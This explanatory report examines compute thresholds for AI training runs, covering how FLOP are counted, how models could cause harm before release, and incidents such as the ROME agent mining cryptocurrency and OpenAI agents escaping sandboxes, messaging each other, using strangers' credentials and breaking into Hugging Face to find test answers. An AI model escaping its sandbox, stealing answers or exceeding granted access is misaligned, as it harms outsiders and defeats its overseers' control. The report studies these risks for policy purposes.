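# Compute thresholds as safety rules for large AI training runs

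## What is a training run, and how is its compute counted?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, spent on training an AI model, above which some rule applies to the model or its developer. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order. Those rules mostly require developers to report large models, test them and guard them against theft. A smaller group of proposals would require developers who plan to use more than a set amount of computation to take extra precautions during training, or would forbid them to start. These proposals rest on the premise that a model can cause an accident during training, before anyone has decided to release it. Judging that premise requires knowing what happens during training, when a model can affect anything outside the training run, and what the rules would count.

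### The stages of a run

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme of multiplications and additions that turns text into a prediction. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as exposing the model to a large amount of data while adjusting its parameters. The data are mostly text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's task is to predict the next token.

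Each training step begins with a batch of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, took in about 16 million tokens per batch. In the forward pass, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next at each position in the text. The training program then compares these probabilities with the actual next tokens and computes an error, called the loss, which is high where the model gave the right token a low probability. In the backward pass, the program works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch. At about 16 million tokens per batch, a run over 15 trillion tokens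 takes more than 900,000 steps.

Every so often the program saves all the parameters to disk as a checkpoint, mainly because chips break. Erben and colleagues put failures at about one every three hours in the training of Llama 3 and one every half hour on a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a developer without a recent checkpoint would have to start again. A checkpoint is also a complete model, so the developer can load it, test it or give it tools, and a thief can copy it, long before the run is over.

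The first and usually the longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. A short stage often follows in which the model learns to imitate worked examples of good answers. Erben and colleagues guess that for Llama 3.1 405B, this stage took about 1 percent as much computation as pretraining.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The task may be a mathematics problem with a known answer or a job that needs software tools, such as repairing a fault in a program. To make a repair, the model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. Tests on the repaired program then give the score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026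 announcement of the model, describes advances in computer use together with "targeted training for professional environments". RL is now common enough that the latest round of MLPerf Training, the industry's benchmark for training speed, includes an RL task (Hardwareluxx, *MLPerf Training v6.1*, 2026).

These stages differ greatly in what they let a model do. In pretraining and imitation, nobody executes the model's output; the program compares a list of probabilities with a text and discards the list. RL on problems with a known answer need not go beyond the training system either. In RL with tools, the model's commands run on actual machines. Developers normally confine them to a sandbox, an isolated environment, and the model's reach then depends on how well the sandbox is built. The same is true when a developer gives tools to a checkpoint to test it, which can happen in the middle of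 pretraining. If a model acts on other computers during a run, it will most likely be in one of those two settings. A rule that treats the run as one uniform block of computation, most of it pretraining, does not distinguish these settings from the rest of the run.

In the broad sense, a training run is the whole process, continuous or staged, of adjusting a model's parameters through computation on data or tasks. Developers update models repeatedly and resume training from old checkpoints, and Erben and colleagues warn that the idea of a discrete training run is becoming ambiguous.

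### FLOP, FLOP/s and the formula for pretraining

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, in a training run. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals, as Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains. A machine's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, partly because many writers use "FLOPs" for both. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Run at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A threshold on training compute limits the total number of operations, so a developer with slower chips can still reach it but takes longer.

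For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, because the computer multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a sum. The backward pass takes about four, two to carry the error back through the model and two to work out how the parameter should change.

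Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has 16,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second, and the run takes 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days. The useful rate is lower than a chip's peak speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for such work in 2024, has a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP/s in the common 16-bit number format, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent of peak as the normal range for the useful rate.

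The example is close to a real case, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that run, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a calculation that also covers the extra work on long texts. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N must be the number of active parameters, which can be far below the advertised size.

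One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration and the share of peak speed achieved. Erben and colleagues found that the results of the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both could be used. That difference is tolerable for a rule that works in powers of ten, but not for a model just under the threshold. The formula has the advantage that a developer can use it before training, and the same study suggests that developers know one to three weeks before the final pretraining begins whether a model will pass a given threshold.

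### Why the formula fails for reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text already exists, and each token passes forward and backward through the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the formula specifically for this case, in which every parameter is active for every token. In RL, the model must first generate its own training material. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter, and the developer may then discard the attempt. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts sampling as 2ND and updating as 6ND, with D counted separately for each.

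Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 64 answers of 10,000 tokens each to one problem, and the developer trains on eight of them. Writing the answers takes 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP, and training on the eight takes 1.9 × 10^17. Applying C = 6ND to only those eight answers would count just over a quarter of the total. The developer also can't predict D with much confidence before the run, because the length of the answers changes as the model learns.

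Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the factor of 6. *Neural Thickets* (2026) uses 8 for GRPO, a popular RL method that compares a group of answers to the same question, and 14 for PPO, an older method that trains a second network alongside the first. The computations listed in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* add up to 10 for GRPO, because they include a separate pass for generating the answers. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) includes generation but no pass through a reference model. All of these counts are defensible, but they give different totals for the same run. None of the formulas covers the work done by the tools, which run on other processors.

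Generating training data can take far more compute than updating the model on it. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017 by having it play Go against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, the system used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the updates would have left out more than 99 percent of this compute.

This mattered little while RL was a small addition. Heim and Koessler advised in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining, since the later stages usually used about 1 percent as much compute and, in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model, about 14 percent. That advice is now dated because the later stages can take a larger share. Roughly 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of 2025, came after pretraining. A slide at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 suggested, somewhat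 ambiguously, that RL had taken as much as pretraining, probably measured in chip time rather than operations. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that feeds into the final model's parameters, including the answers a model generates for its own training, but leaving out experiments that the developer abandons. That exclusion seems reasonable for rules about released models but is harder to defend for rules about training accidents, because an abandoned run can also go wrong. Regulators must also decide whether a new model's total includes the compute of older models it builds on.

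### How large current runs are

Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of models. It finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model it puts above 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. If current trends continue, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

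For the closed models of 2026, whose parameters the developers keep secret, only outside estimates of training compute exist. The highest estimate in the press is almost 10^27 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives this figure and explains that its figures are estimates because the large companies give no details of their training. The figure originally came from the New York Times, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

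| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from hardware, duration and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, marked as speculative |
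| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, largest known run as of September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | almost 10^27 | Internazionale, outside estimate |

One can roughly check the last figure. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports 100,000 chips and a duration of 90 to 120 days, without giving a source for the duration. To reach 10^27 FLOP in that time, each chip would have to deliver 1.0 to 1.3 × 10^15 useful FLOP/s. That is more than an H100 can do in 16-bit format, but it is plausible for newer chips or for an 8-bit format, which doubles the speed. A contributor to *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, arrives at about the same size for Anthropic's Claude Mythos by assuming 200,000 H100s or their equivalent, three months and 40 percent of peak. That estimate rests on guessed inputs and could easily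 be off by a factor of two either way. When Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2, according to its own check on models with known compute.

### What a threshold can be used for

A compute threshold can be used in three ways. It can select runs for scrutiny, so that a developer whose run passes the threshold has to notify someone, run tests, or explain its precautions, but may continue. It can require permission, so that a run may not start, or may not continue past the threshold, until the developer has met stated conditions and an authority has agreed. It can also be a cap, which no run may exceed without special permission, and requests for that permission are refused by default. A threshold that is good enough for selecting runs may be much too crude for a cap, because wrongly including a run creates unnecessary paperwork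 in the first case and prevents a model from being built in the second.

Thresholds can also be based on capability or risk. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, for example at breaking into computer systems, above which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard risk thresholds as the ideal but find current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They would rely mainly on capability thresholds and use compute only as an initial filter for scrutiny and some precautions, such as security, because compute is the least directly related to actual harm of the three measures.

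On that view, a compute threshold should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, though deciding that is most of what permission rules and caps are for. Yet Koessler and colleagues also list the start of a large training run among the high-stakes decisions that companies make. At that point, the new model's abilities can't be measured because it doesn't exist yet. The developer has tests of earlier models, forecasts based on those tests, and a planned amount of compute. Someone who thinks the danger begins only at release can wait for better evidence, but anyone who thinks it begins during the run has to decide using those three things or write a rule that stops the run partway to test a checkpoint.

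## How could a model cause harm before it is released?

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists ways a model can cause harm before release. A thief can copy the model, an employee can misuse it, and a model working as an agent, taking many actions with little human direction, can pursue something nobody intended. METR thinks this could happen even during training. Testing a product just before it goes on sale, as carmakers do with crash tests, makes sense when the main danger is to the buyer, because the product hurts nobody while it sits in the factory. METR accepts this approach for AI so far as the harm comes from malicious customers or mass adoption.

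Only some of these harms are accidents. If an employee tells an unreleased model to break into a bank's computers and it does, that is misuse. A training accident is unintended harm caused by a model, or by an error in its training, before its developer releases it. For example, the model might break into the bank's computers because a training task rewarded it for finding a certain file. Background checks and access logs help prevent misuse by employees, but they do little about a sandbox that fails to contain the model or a badly chosen training reward.

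### The comparison with a laboratory leak

METR points out that society requires strong security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens, and from developers of nuclear technology, long before anyone uses their work. The comparison with a laboratory leak is useful because in both cases the hazard exists before anyone decides to use it, and the people at risk live outside the building and had no say in the work. Precautions also have to be ready before the work starts, because a leak cannot be undone.

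A leaked virus, however, can start an epidemic without goals or tools, because it needs only a host whose cells will copy it. A model's parameters are a file of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and gives it text. Even then, it produces only more text unless a program carries out what it writes. A leaked model can therefore cause harm only if someone runs it, and a model still inside the developer's building can do so only if it is connected to something it can damage.

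In other ways the comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Unlike a virus, a model that can run commands may search for gaps in its sandbox. If getting through one leads to a higher score, training makes the same behaviour more likely. Microbiologists also usually know which pathogens they are handling and can choose precautions to match, while the developer of a new model has to choose them based on forecasts.

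### Four routes to harm

A model could most directly cause harm before release during reinforcement learning with software tools. Suppose it has to repair a faulty program and the answer is on another machine, outside the sandbox. Fetching the answer would raise its score, which depends only on whether the repair passes the tests. To use invented numbers, if one attempt in a million includes a successful step outside the sandbox, a run of ten million attempts will include about ten such steps. The training program will then adjust the model towards those attempts, because they scored well. This mechanism requires tools, a gap in the isolation that the model can exploit, a score that does not penalise leaving the task, and monitoring too slow to intervene, but it does not require malice or a long-range plan. Serious harm also requires something vulnerable outside the sandbox.

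Second, an error in the objective or the code could produce a harmful model that staff then use. For example, a reversed sign in the training code can make highly rated answers less likely instead of more likely. This happened at OpenAI, where a code cleanup turned a model obscene overnight. Staff notice an error that obvious as soon as they read the output. A subtler error, such as a score that favours programs that pass tests over programs that work, could go unnoticed even after staff start using the model daily.

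*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists sensitive jobs that internal models can do, including AI research, writing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A flawed model that writes training data can pass its flaw on to a successor, and a flawed model that evaluates other models can hide their flaws. OpenAI staff can give internal models access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal systems, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report by IT之家 on the company's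 safety policy.

This route leads to harm only if the error gets through whatever tests come before internal use and staff give the model permissions that make the error damaging. Outside tests may come too late to help. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked developers when those tests took place. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, while another reported that all outside tests of scheming and cyber-offence, among other things, had come before it. Much internal use also takes place after the training run has ended, so a rule that governs only the run can prevent a bad model from being created but does not control what staff do with it afterwards.

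A dangerous ability can also appear between two checks. In a 65-day run with a test every ten days, the developer's latest results may be up to ten days old. An ability that grows slowly should show up weakly in an earlier test, so the main worry is abilities that grow fast or that nobody thought to test. The ability does no harm by itself, but the delay may leave precautions too weak when someone gives the checkpoint tools, lets staff use it, or stores it under protection chosen on the basis of the last test.

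Finally, an unfinished model's weights (its parameters) can be stolen or leaked. At two bytes per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in under two hours. A thief needs a way past the developer's security, enough chips to run the model, and a checkpoint good enough to be useful or worth training further, but doesn't need tools inside the training run or the model's cooperation. Weights can also leak by accident, for instance if an engineer leaves a storage server open to the internet, but the harm that follows is usually misuse.

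The possibility of theft also makes the risk from training harder to end than the risk from release. METR observes that a developer can end misuse by customers by taking the model offline, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But if the developer stops a training run, the weights still exist and someone can steal them. Deleting every copy would solve the problem, but the developer would have to write off the cost of the run.

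### The argument in premises

The case for special rules on large runs can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. A model's abilities grow with the scale of its training.
2. Nobody can reliably predict when a particular dangerous ability will arrive.
3. During training, the model has some channel to the outside world.
4. The safeguards around the model were designed for a weaker one.

If all four premises hold, a large enough run can produce a model that its surroundings fail to contain before the developer knows it needs stronger containment. The premises support the possibility of this outcome, but they don't establish its probability or single out a particular number of operations.

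There is also an unstated assumption that the model would use its channel to do harm. A very capable model that keeps to its task causes no accident in training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that losing control of a model depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On that view, the size of a run is one factor in the danger, and the developer can change the others.

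**Abilities grow with scale.** This is broadly true, and figures OpenAI recently published illustrate it. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He measures progress by log-perplexity, the model's loss on text held back from training. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the values and the abilities that appeared with them. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual,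 these large gains in ability accompanied a fairly small improvement in prediction, since the probability a model typically gave the right token was 37 percent at 0.99 and is 45 percent at 0.8.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal log-perplexity in the same figures, although the models are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. The premise holds if "scale" includes every stage of training and better methods, but it is much weaker as a claim about the amount of pretraining, because abilities rose for most of those three years while OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed on this measure.

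**It is hard to predict which abilities will appear, and when.** The evidence for this is better. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them today. His uncertainty is notable because he has access to every internal measurement, but he was also arguing for common limits on training, and uncertainty helps that argument.

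His main example compares two finished models, so it doesn't show how quickly the ability appeared during training. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year, and important results began to arrive one after another when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The ability may have appeared overnight during that model's training, or it may have grown over several weeks in which nobody posed the problems to a checkpoint. The difference matters for a rule on training runs because frequent checks would catch gradual growth but might miss a sudden jump. Mowshowitz also doubts how much the lower log-perplexity caused the new results, since so much else was improving at the same time.

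**The model has some channel to the world.** This depends on the stage and on the developer's choices. In pretraining, the model has no means of acting. In RL with tools, it should be able to act only inside the sandbox, but developers find that hard to guarantee. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company cut many connections to its training environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents search for weaknesses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found a way to get limited internet access through almost every remaining service.

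OpenAI has since patched the faults and now trains its most capable models without internet access. A developer can therefore make this premise largely false if it accepts the inconvenience. The model regains a route to the outside world when staff start to use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) relies on sandboxes during research, then on alignment tests and close monitoring once the company deploys the model internally. At that stage, safety depends less on isolation and much more on whether the model behaves well.

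**Safeguards fit a weaker model than the one being trained.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards in the summer of 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. In both cases, the ability came before the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar lag built in. It requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a Critical threshold, whatever the company's plans for release. This rule covers training, which many release-based policies do not, but it applies only once the model has the ability.

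Some safeguards may also become less effective as models become more capable. Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to keep getting worse, and expects models to become more aware that they are being tested or trained. If so, applying last year's checks more carefully won't be enough.

A developer can, however, build stronger containment than its current model needs before it trains the next one. A company that repeats what others did a year earlier also knows roughly which abilities to expect. The premise applies most clearly to frontier developers and to those who copy their training methods without their precautions.

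### Is pretraining hazardous on its own?

Critics of compute rules can accept much of this argument and still object that it doesn't apply to pretraining, which makes up most of a large run. A model has no means of acting during pretraining, because the training program only scores its predictions and then discards them. The model doesn't influence which text comes next, and it keeps only small changes to its parameters between batches. Training also doesn't reward it for affecting anything. If the model changed its predictions to serve some purpose other than accuracy, the loss would rise and the next update would counteract the change.

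On this view, even a very capable model is harmless while it is only predicting text. The danger begins when the developer connects it to tools or lets staff use it, and both are deliberate steps that an inspector could identify. A rule could apply to those steps rather than to the weeks or months of computation before them. A compute threshold may well take effect in the middle of pretraining, when the model can't cause harm, and may miss a small RL run that trains an existing model with tools and a badly designed reward.

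One of OpenAI's own recommendations fits the objection fairly well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, where the model acts. The recommendation does not mention pretraining.

Pretraining creates something worth stealing, which is a risk regardless of what the model itself might do. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 partly for this reason. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. But theft leads to misuse rather than to an accident in the sense used here. The risk of theft justifies strict security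 from the first valuable checkpoint onwards, but it justifies a limit on the computation itself only if the developer can't provide that security.

A developer may also test a checkpoint with tools before pretraining is over, so the stages are less separate than the objection assumes. The hazard still comes from the tools, though, and a rule about giving tools to checkpoints would deal with it.

A better reply is that waiting until the model exists may leave too little time to prepare. If Pachocki is right that later methods mostly harness what pretraining has already produced, then the start of pretraining largely settles how capable the model will be once someone connects it to other systems. Stronger isolation and better monitoring take months to build. A developer who waits until the model exists will have spent a great deal of money on it, will have competitors close behind, and will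 want to use it. Amodei's outline for legislation follows similar reasoning. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin either training or internal deployment, and regulators could block both. The objector can reply that a finished model can stay in isolation for as long as the preparations take, but advocates of early rules have reason to worry that a company under pressure would not keep it there.

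The 2023 proposal for two compute thresholds is partly consistent with the objection. Below its lower threshold, it allows evaluators to test a model after training has finished, provided that nobody has yet put the model's outputs in contact with people or vulnerable computer systems. It therefore treats the computation for smaller models as safe and relies on isolation. To justify inspectors during larger runs, its supporters need a reason why isolation would stop working as models grow. They have one for RL with tools, since OpenAI's own search found ways out through almost every service it had left connected. That evidence does not apply to pretraining, where the model cannot run commands to search for a way out. If accidents are the concern, the strictest conditions should apply when a large model first receives tools or users. Protection of the weights should start early in pretraining,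 and both measures should be decided before the run begins.

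## What has gone wrong during training so far?

Developers have described four cases of something going wrong while they were training a model: a coding error at OpenAI in 2019, unauthorised activity by an Alibaba agent called ROME, a series of escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes in May 2026, and another escape at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. The far better known attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during evaluations, though press accounts tend not to separate it from the training incidents. The distinction matters because a limit on training runs would not prevent an accident in a test or in everyday office use, unless something in the training led to it.

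### A reversed sign in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early attempt to train a language model with RL to write text that people rate highly. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. While tidying the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward.

That mistake alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for drifting from ordinary language, so the model stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote little else. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

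The model had no tools and nobody had deployed it, so the only harm was a wasted run and some unpleasant text for the raters to read. The team suggested letting any rater stop a run that was going wrong. The error is mostly of historical interest, but it shows that a run can go badly wrong without the model reaching anything outside the run.

### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own paper, reports that the ROME case occurred during RL with access to tools. The agent was learning to complete tasks by running code on machines in Alibaba's cloud. The first warning came from the security systems guarding those machines, not from the training curves. The activity they flagged included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team concluded that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine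 and diverted some of its training processors to mining.

The team lists the damage as lost computing capacity, higher costs, and legal and reputational exposure, and names no outside victim. It responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data.

This is the oddest of the four cases, because mining cryptocurrency does not raise an agent's score on a programming task, whereas stealing the answer does. The team matched the timing of the suspicious traffic to episodes in which the agent was running code. This is evidence against an ordinary break-in by human intruders, who also mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. It therefore seems well established that the behaviour occurred during training, but the reason for it is less clear. The team thinks it arose spontaneously as RL changed the model.

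### OpenAI's training runs of May 2026

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face attack and the events that preceded it. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began RL runs in May and June for several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate with each other.

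OpenAI's technical report describes events starting on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. This made the task impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept trying for a long time and eventually attempted to break out through a shared internal service, but failed. On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to get onto the internet.

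Agents caused minor harm to outsiders in May. On 13 May, an agent in the run that was missing the file used a stranger's Hugging Face credentials to look for that file. On 26 May, agents in a separate research workload used six people's credentials to create material on the platform. The technical report does not say whether that workload was training or evaluation.

An internal team at OpenAI saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. Both were evidence that the company's training environments were not fully contained, but it did not act on that evidence effectively for five weeks. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand the significance of either. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

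### Where the Hugging Face attack belongs

The attack itself took place during evaluations. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 26 June, agents in this test took control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

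Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the activity came from one unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and began to stop the evaluations. It later quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its large RL runs.

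The attack is therefore not direct evidence about what happens during training, but training probably helped to cause it. According to the technical report, the research model was in training during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. In one of the runs that contributed to this model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during a contributing run. OpenAI says only that the reinforced behaviour may have contributed to the attack, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

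A permit to start the run in April would have changed nothing, because everyone believed the sandboxes were secure. A duty to stop and investigate when agents escaped in late May might have prevented the July attack, because the company would have had to fix the leak before the model learned more from it.

OpenAI had also misjudged which stage needed the most monitoring. Before the attack, it concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal deployments, which it considered its riskiest workloads because they combine capable models with tools and networks. The monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the attack took place.

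### The escape of 20 September and the pause

The September incident happened during a training run, after OpenAI had put much stronger controls in place. According to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches turned up nothing useful, it guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked there for the answer. Then it tested its network restrictions, found a gap, and reached a public chatbot.

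After a trial question about the capital of France, it sent the chatbot 18 more questions. It included clues from the task in 14 of them and asked for ways to get wider web access in the other four. OpenAI's account mentions no damage to anyone outside.

This time, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, though it was right that monitoring would catch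 the model if it did.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, as IT之家 reports from the company's later account. OpenAI also added two independent layers of blocking and decided never to resume training the model involved. A badly designed reward makes this sort of accident more likely, but the agent got out even though its reward already penalised what it did, which suggests that better scoring alone won't solve the problem.

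Press reports gave different impressions of what caused the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, linked it to agents' behaviour on federal websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. OpenAI's report gives the September escape as the reason. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled a few days later, was not one of the paused models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

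OpenAI had paused some RL training earlier because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped RL on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. An accident in evaluation therefore helped lead a developer to halt training, which makes it even easier to confuse evaluation accidents with training accidents.

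### Incidents at other stages

Anthropic's disclosed breaches also happened during evaluations, as did Meta's, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Both companies' models had likewise accessed real organisations. In another evaluation, at the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol used real accounts and services outside the test range. According to OpenAI, the institute had not approved this, but the server the model set up did not work and there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted it.

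OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that clearly happened during internal use. The company gave a few staff access to a model trained to work on problems for long periods. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

It is unclear whether the incidents on federal websites happened during training. Condon describes agents that found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information, and agents that took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. These agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites, but the Associated Press does not say whether they were doing a training task, a test or ordinary work. Until OpenAI clarifies this, these cases should not count as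 evidence for or against a rule on training.

| Incident | Stage | Model and tools | Harm | How it came to light, and the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward, OpenAI, 2019 | Training (RL) | GPT-2, no tools | Obscene text, none of it released | Staff saw it after the run and published the error |
| ROME, reported 2025 | Training (RL) | ROME, running code in the cloud | Diverted processors, unauthorised outside connection | Security alerts; team added safety data |
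| OpenAI runs, May 2026 | Training (RL) | Unreleased research models, tools in sandboxes | Internet access, use of a stranger's credentials | A team noticed in late May; no effective response until July |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Evaluation | Unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, tools in sandboxes | Break-in at another company | Alert on 19 July; tests stopped, weights quarantined, RL paused |
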